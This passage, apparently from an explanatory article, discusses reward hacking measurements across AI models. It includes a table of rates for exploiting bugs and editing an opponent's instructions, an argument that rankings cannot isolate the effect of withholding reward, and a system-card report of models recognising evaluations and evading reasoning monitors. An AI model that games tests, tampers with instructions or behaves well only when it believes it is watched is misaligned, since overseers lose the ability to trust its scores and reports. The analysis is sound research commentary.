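| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest average of the twelve models tested, but it still exploited bugs in more than a quarter of its sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least likely to exploit a bug but the most likely to edit its opponent's instructions. A developer who trained a model to stop using one of these hacks and tested only for that hack would learn little about the others.

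None of these rates isolates the effect of withholding reward, because they come from finished models whose developers use different data, rewards, monitors and instructions, and change many of these from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra may hack less than Gemini 3.8 Flash because OpenAI closed more loopholes, because it penalised hacks more heavily, or because the model never learned as many hacks. To attribute a low rate to extinction, a developer would need to publish the rate for the same model before and after its hacks stopped earning reward, with little else changed.

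The wider trend is also hard to infer from a ranking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. This is compatible with low rates for some of the strongest models, because a company may suppress the kinds of hack that evaluators know how to count while the remaining hacks become harder to recognise.

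OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model, gives a further reason for caution. The card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of awareness that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading as this trend continues. The published figures don't indicate that such awareness produced the low score on Gray Swan's test, but the score can't rule it out. A model would also score 0.8 percent if it identified nine tests in ten as tests and behaved perfectly in those, but hacked 8 percent of the time in the rest.
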